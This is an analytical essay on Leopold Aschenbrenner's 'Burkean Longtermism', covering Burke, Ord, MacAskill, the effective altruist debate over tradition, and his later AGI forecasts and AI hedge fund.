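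MacAskill thinks moral progress depends on people who defy custom. *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022) quotes a passage in which he holds up Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century Quaker who campaigned against slavery and was regarded as a weirdo. He says we need "morally motivated heretics" who can put up with ridicule. A strong prior in favor of inherited mores would have given most of Lay's neighbors reason to ignore him.

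Aschenbrenner has an answer in his fourth proposition, since a society that lets people like Lay speak can discover that an old practice is wrong. Schmidt and Barrett give longtermists much the same advice, arguing that free societies are less likely to lock in mistaken values and may be better at learning. But this part of Aschenbrenner's argument relies on toleration, not reverence for the past.

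Trial and error also works only when people survive the error. Ord argues that existential risks call for "foresight rather than trial and error" because they allow no second chance. Humanity has never gone extinct, so there is also no past frequency to consult. Ord recommends estimating the probability of these risks from whatever evidence is available, as courts and banks do with other uncertain events.

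The record can also be falsely reassuring. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so nuclear deterrence might appear to be passing the test of time. But in October 1962, as Ord recounts, the captain of a Soviet submarine near Cuba ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed to fire it. The flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard and refused. On the other three submarines, the consent of the captain and political officer would have been enough to fire.

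History is still useful for judging new dangers if we study similar dangers from the past. Ord does this himself when he asks whether a catastrophe could destroy civilization. The Black Death killed between 20 and 50 percent of Europe's people and civilization there survived, so he infers that a worldwide collapse would probably require a death rate above 50 percent. A Burkean could reason in the same way from plagues to engineered pandemics. But natural plagues had no designer trying to make them worse, and one needs a model of the particular case to judge how much that matters. Aschenbrenner warns against this inside view in the essay, but he had already built such a model in his paper on growth and risk.

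His warning is more persuasive when it concerns remedies. Schmidt and Barrett discuss the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario in which people could one day build weapons of mass destruction in a garage, and preventing it might require worldwide surveillance. A government with that much power could become a permanent tyranny. Distrust of grand schemes is a safeguard against this, and longtermists who worry about tyranny have their own reasons to share that distrust.

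### Where the priorities part

The two views recommend much the same thing on pandemics and war, at least for now. According to Ord's second chapter, the international body responsible for the ban on biological weapons had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than it costs to run an average McDonald's. One can find that too little without considering the distant future. Schmidt and Barrett cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that most measures against extinction and similar catastrophes would pass the cost-benefit tests of rich countries even if only people alive today counted.

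The disagreement begins after a government has taken the cheap precautions. In the worked example, someone with equal concern values a further cut in risk about 1,100 times as much as someone whose concern fades without limit, and so would keep spending long after the other had stopped. In Riedener's example, the United States can either help Ukraine or slightly reduce the risk from AI, and strong longtermism makes 43 million Ukrainians practically irrelevant to the choice. Riedener thinks the United States should spend more on AI safety and also help the Ukrainians for their own sake. Aschenbrenner suggests a similar compromise when he says such risks "might be less totalizing", though he doesn't say what should limit their priority.

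His "more patient longtermism" is also open to people with no interest in Burke. Schmidt and Barrett describe a patient approach to reform that tries to make institutions better at improving themselves, rather than aiming at a blueprint for the distant future. A utilitarian could adopt this approach simply because forecasts are unreliable.

Total utilitarians and Aschenbrenner both have reason to worry about low birth rates. For total utilitarians, a shrinking population is a loss because every additional happy life makes the world better, and because more people will have more ideas. Aschenbrenner adds that children give their parents a stake in the future. If childless people turned out to care about the future just as much, he would lose this extra reason and have only the utilitarian ones. Burke, in two passages from the appendix, treats a growing population as a sign that a government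 can't be very bad. By that standard, many of the richest and most peaceful countries today would look badly governed, which is a reason to doubt the standard.

Religion is a clearer point of difference. Burke calls it "the basis of civil society" and warns that if people throw off Christianity, some degrading superstition may replace it. Aschenbrenner only expresses unease about secularization. A utilitarian longtermist could share that unease if religion led people to have more children or plan further ahead, but would drop it if something else did so more effectively. Burke also thought religion was true. Aschenbrenner doesn't say whether its truth matters, and unless it does, his argument for religion is a utilitarian one.

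Economic growth is the hardest of the essay's priorities to reconcile with the rest. Countries that have grown rich have generally had smaller families and, with some exceptions, become less religious. Aschenbrenner wants growth but regrets both of these changes. Sustained growth is also only about 250 years old, a shorter record than his appeal to history suggests. A strict believer in the test of time would have had little reason to welcome it in 1800, when it was putting people out of old trades and moving them off the land.

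Burke didn't see a conflict. He wrote that the idea of inheritance "leaves acquisition free, but it secures what it acquires". Quebec is a more recent case that partly supports him. As Dees recounts, its traditional culture centered on the French language and the Catholic Church, and its ideal was a large, devout farming family. After French speakers took over the provincial government, the culture became more urban and cosmopolitan and depended less on farming and religion, but the Québécois still thought of themselves as one people with a shared past. Dees attributes the change more to politics than to growth, so the case only suggests that an inheritance can survive a great deal of modernization. But the large families and the religion faded, and those are the parts Aschenbrenner most wants to keep.

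Aschenbrenner might say that protecting religious communities with many children also protects growth, if Chad Jones is right that growth needs ever more researchers. But this only works if enough of those children become researchers, and many of those who do may then have small families. If a country had to choose between faster growth and larger, more devout families, Cowen's example would be a reason to choose growth, while the essay's concerns about sterility would be a reason to choose the families.

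## Reception and Aschenbrenner's later work, 2021 to 2026

"Burkean Longtermism" has drawn little documented response, most of it from Richard Fisher. His Vox article of March 2023, *To make the present feel more meaningful, think beyond it*, quotes Aschenbrenner's closing hope about the long arc of time and his line about civilization as an "intergenerational enterprise". Fisher approves of both, but he objects to the name, which makes Burke's idea sound like one kind of longtermism. He argues that the duty to posterity came first and that longtermism is "a modern variant" of it.

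Fisher's evidence comes from well outside Burke's tradition. Under the Seventh Generation principle, which people usually trace to the Great Law of the Iroquois Confederacy, a decision should benefit the next seven generations. Some Native American scholars read it as covering the span from a person's great-grandfather to their great-grandchild, which is also the span of Aschenbrenner's family story. Fisher's other example comes from Cecil Abungu, a researcher who collects cases of long-term thinking in Africa. Among the Meru of Kenya, young men raided a neighboring community's cattle every year but left some behind, so that the next generation could go raiding and win the same status. The Meru practice is good evidence that people can look after posterity without any philosophy. It also shows that a duty to one's own posterity can leave out everyone else, including the neighbors who lost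 their cattle.

Fisher is right about the dates. It is less clear that longtermism is a variant of the older duty, because he also contrasts Burke's partnership with a "god-like" habit of adding up well-being across time. If this adding up is what makes longtermism distinctive, then longtermism resembles the older traditions but did not develop from them.

Fisher and Aschenbrenner both think we can't predict what later generations will value, but they also draw different lessons from this. Fisher concludes that the greatest thing we can leave those generations is choice, whereas Aschenbrenner wants to hand on particular habits and institutions.

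Fisher adds that Aschenbrenner co-wrote parts of *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill's book, which argues from ever-wider moral circles. This would fit with Aschenbrenner telling Yeoh in 2021 that he would spend the next year as a research fellow at Forethought, a foundation MacAskill directed. If Fisher is right, Aschenbrenner helped with the best-known statement of the view he had criticized, though he could have worked on a chapter about economic stagnation, say, without accepting the book's moral premises.

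Someone who shared Fisher's article on a forum for effective altruists called the passage about Aschenbrenner probably their favorite part. The extract they quoted ends just before Fisher's correction. The post had a score of 22 and no comments. Cowen had linked to Aschenbrenner's new blog in November 2020, in Marginal Revolution's *Tuesday assorted links* (2020), but he doesn't seem to have responded to the essay, which uses him as its canonical example.

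The silence may be partly because Aschenbrenner asked longtermists to change so little. A longtermist could agree that the movement should take conservative sensibilities seriously and carry on as before. Effective altruists who wanted a Burkean argument could also cite Ord's book. *Response to Torres The Case Against Longtermism*, a reply to a prominent critic, credits Ord with showing that longtermism has affinities with conservatism and with obligations to the past.

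### Related arguments among effective altruists

Effective altruists argued about tradition and the past in these years, though nothing suggests that they got the idea from Aschenbrenner. In *What We Owe the Past*, posted in May 2022, Austin Chen imagines a conservationist who leaves money to save the rainforests. By 2100 the grandchildren have spent it on filling the earth with puppies, pandas and a few other cute species, and Chen thinks they owe the dead conservationist something better.

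Many commenters on *What We Owe the Past* had doubts. One accepted that people in the past may have been right where we are wrong, but saw no sign that people today give past opinions too little weight. The same commenter denied that we can improve a dead person's experiences, because the past has already happened. Another pointed out that some utilitarians think a person is better off whenever they get what they wanted, even if they never learn of it.

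Aschenbrenner can ignore the dispute about benefiting the dead, because he treats tradition only as evidence. The doubt about whether people neglect past opinions is a bigger problem for him. Advising people to adopt a strong prior in favor of inherited habits is useful only if they don't already have one, and he never shows that longtermists give tradition too little weight.

Another commenter thought that effective altruists relied too much on the utilitarian case for longtermism and neglected cooperation between generations. He argued that if Chen at 27 abandons the commitments he made at 17, he has strong evidence that he will abandon his present ones by 37. The same reasoning applies to a society, since a generation that discards what it inherited has less reason to expect what it leaves behind to last. Burke made a similar point when he warned that if each generation changed the state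 as it pleased, none could link with the next, and men would be little better than "the flies of a summer". Even a selfish generation therefore has some reason to respect its ancestors, if it cares what happens to its own projects.

In September 2022 a pseudonymous blogger, Cold Button Issues, published the closest parallel to Aschenbrenner's distrust of grand plans, *The Base Rate of Longtermism Is Bad*. The blogger accepts the philosophy of longtermism but thinks that movements built on it tend to fail. Benjamin Franklin left money to Boston and Philadelphia to gather interest for 200 years. It grew to about $5 million in Boston and $2 million in Philadelphia and mostly went to a private college, a trivial result compared with the rest of Franklin's life. The Ford Foundation turned left within decades, against the wishes of the family that had endowed it. Communists accepted enormous bloodshed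 for the sake of a future utopia and, by the blogger's estimate, plausibly killed nearly 100 million people. Religions did better, since several have shaped people's values for centuries. The blogger concludes that we should think of history as a ladder, get safely up the next few rungs and leave the rest to our descendants.

Readers of Cold Button Issues questioned the record. One noted that supporters of perpetual foundations expect at least 90 percent of them to achieve next to nothing, and count on the rare success to make up for the failures. The same reader added that we should compare results per unit of effort, because so few people have ever worked mainly for the far future. Another offered successes, such as Lincoln's appeal to "unborn millions to come" in favor of abolishing slavery, and the US Constitution, whose mention of posterity Aschenbrenner borrowed for his blog. Nobody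 had a representative sample. Aschenbrenner has the same problem, because anyone who tells us to consult history must decide which cases count.

In the same discussion, a commenter wrote that political conservatism has traditionally been more longtermist than revolutionary movements such as communism. Conservatives, he said, ask whether it is worth giving up something that has worked for dozens of generations, and whether a new arrangement would hold up against propaganda, selfish elites and foreign powers. He compared this to the game theory that effective altruists apply to AI and to weapons. His comment supports the test of time with a reason Aschenbrenner left out, which is that an old institution has already survived many attempts to exploit it. That should reassure us only about the kinds of attack it has faced, and not about new ones such as engineered viruses.

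A later forum essay, *Longtermism and the Ethics of Intergenerational Meddling*, applies the argument from the medieval longtermist to the nineteenth century. Its author argues that if our ancestors then had been able to design our world, they might have locked in their gender roles and colonial hierarchies. The author would rather we act like gardeners, who tend the soil without knowing what will bloom, than like architects. Aschenbrenner would probably like the image. But the author also worries that even well-meant efforts to preserve our moral priorities could confine later generations, which would be an odd worry for a Burkean, who wants to preserve a good deal. The hardest example is a future in which people choose to live in digital pods with AI companions. The author doubts that we have the right to prevent this. A Burkean would try to raise children who didn't want such a life, which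 is also a kind of meddling. The essay had a score of 2 and one comment.

*Crosspost article on polarisation against longtermism*, which is aimed at critics on the political left, makes only the general argument that people can care about future generations without accepting utilitarianism. This argument is compatible with Burke's views, but equally with those of many of his opponents.

### From growth research to AI

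In his 2021 interview with Yeoh, Aschenbrenner put forecasts that AI would bring growth of 20 percent a year among people's "crazy ideas". But he also described an objection to his own growth paper, that the danger may come from a single transition to a world with advanced AI rather than from the general level of technology. Anyone who believed that, he said, would probably want slower growth, so that the transition came "a bit later when we're a bit wiser".

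Aschenbrenner had considered an academic career in economics. In a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Leopold Aschenbrenner on AGI, and security matters* (2024) reprints, he recalls that Cowen called him one of the top young economists Cowen had met but advised against graduate school. Cowen also introduced him to "the Twitter weirdos", and Aschenbrenner decided he had to move west again. He then worked for a charity attached to Sam Bankman-Fried's crypto exchange FTX, which failed in 2022. Son (2026) reports in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* that critics brought this up again four years later.

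By 2023 Aschenbrenner was writing about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He wrote in one post on *For Our Posterity* that far fewer people work on alignment than one might think, but that the problem is solvable. In another he wrote that alignment could be "key to beating China". He joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which sought ways to control AI systems more capable than their supervisors. The team's work on "weak-to-strong generalization" tested whether a weaker supervisor could successfully train a stronger model. Collin Burns, whom Aschenbrenner had thanked for comments on "Burkean Longtermism", was its lead author.

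Aschenbrenner also wrote a reply to Cowen, who had argued on his blog in 2023 that nobody could foresee what AI would do and that people should press ahead with it. Cowen, whom Aschenbrenner had chosen as his example, was applying roughly the essay's epistemic humility to AI. In the summary on his own blog, Aschenbrenner answered that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, would effectively be "the most powerful weapon man has ever created". He rejected both a permanent lockdown and a free-for-all.

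In June 2024, after leaving OpenAI, Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a 165-page series of essays. Its central forecast is AGI by 2027. He reaches it by "counting the OOMs", or orders of magnitude. He adds up the tenfold increases in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and extends both trends for a few more years. He also includes what he calls "unhobbling", changes such as giving a model tools or letting it work on a problem for longer. He then argues that AI systems could take over AI research and fit a decade of progress into a year or less. He now thought that economic growth of 30 percent a year or more was possible.

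### What carried over

Aschenbrenner's home page still featured "Burkean Longtermism" in November 2026, in the same list as *Situational Awareness*. He also writes there of securing the blessings of liberty for posterity. He evidently isn't embarrassed by the essay, though its listing doesn't prove he still believes everything in it.

China is the clearest link between the essay and Aschenbrenner's later work. Before the essay, he wrote a post about America's economic dependence on China as a security weakness. In 2021 he told Yeoh that if the rivalry heated up, an alliance with a united Europe would immediately double the size of the bloc opposing China. In June 2024 he discussed Chinese espionage at AI companies with Patel, who put "The Return of History" in the episode's title. The phrase fits the essay's sixth proposition, which treats war and tyranny as permanent dangers despite a few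 peaceful decades.

But the rivalry also changed what he recommended. In 2021 he said that believing in a dangerous AI transition was a reason to go slower. By 2024 he believed in one, but he wanted the United States to reach advanced AI first.

### A change of mind or a change of method

The argument that Aschenbrenner simply followed the evidence is fairly strong. His view of AI in 2021 was tentative, and within two years OpenAI had released a model that wrote working code and passed professional exams. Someone who takes epistemic humility seriously should change his mind in response to such evidence. Patience also makes sense only when there is enough time, and he had come to think there was very little.

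This explains part of the change. Aschenbrenner had already expected powerful language models, so their arrival confirmed one of his forecasts, but he revised his view of what would follow. Better models are evidence that AI is improving quickly, but only indirect evidence that it will soon automate its own research and then transform the economy, so he needed a theory to support that conclusion.

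His critics can call that theory an inside view. *Situational Awareness* starts with trend lines based on years of data, so that part of the argument has a historical basis. The later steps have no such record, since no economy has ever grown at 30 percent a year because machines replaced its researchers. His tone had also changed. He had earlier written "Tradition is smarter than you", but now he told readers that "virtually nobody is pricing in" what was coming, which made him an example of his own "irony of longtermism".

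Aschenbrenner could reply that the essay warned only against schemes to "positively steer" the future, and that he was trying to prevent a catastrophe and a tyranny, which are old threats in a new form. But the medieval longtermist could have said the same, since he believed that unbelievers were going to hell.

The part of Aschenbrenner's later work that is hardest to reconcile with the essay is "The Project", his name for an American government effort to build superintelligence, comparable to the program that built the atomic bomb. He mainly predicts it, but he also thinks it is necessary. In 2021 he had trusted in competition and experiment. A single national project would leave much less room for either, though he might answer that nobody wants rival companies experimenting with the most powerful weapon in history.

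Burke's career partly supports Aschenbrenner. In 1790 Burke predicted that the French army would end up obeying a popular general, who would then be master of the whole republic. Napoleon seized power nine years later. Burke also spent his last years urging Britain to keep fighting revolutionary France. He distrusted grand plans but still made a bold forecast and demanded urgent action, so urgency alone doesn't make Aschenbrenner a bad Burkean. However, Burke was predicting what would follow when people destroyed old institutions, and he had much history to draw on.

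Aschenbrenner also bet money on his forecast by founding an investment firm focused on AGI. Its hedge fund, also named Situational Awareness, had gained more than 1,000 percent by June 2026. In July, according to Son, the fund's lenders demanded more collateral because semiconductor stocks were falling. The fund sold its leveraged stock positions to the investment firm Citadel at a discount, and its assets dropped from a peak of $45 billion to around $10 billion. Son cites reports of leverage of up to 400 percent. If that means the fund's holdings were worth four times its own money, it would lose 40 percent of that money if the holdings fell 10 percent, and all of it if they fell 25 percent.

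The losses are weak evidence about whether AGI will arrive by 2027, because share prices can fall while the technology keeps improving. They are better evidence about method, because a heavily leveraged investor has to be right about timing as well as direction and may run out of money before correcting a mistake. The essay's emphasis on error correction would have supported smaller bets. Aschenbrenner seems to have drawn a different lesson. By August he had returned with a $400 million bet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*). The fund then rebuilt a substantial portfolio of AI stocks and options before another selloff in October (Hedgeweek, *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*). He has since been exploring a relaunch that would resume leveraged trading (Hedgeweek, *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*).
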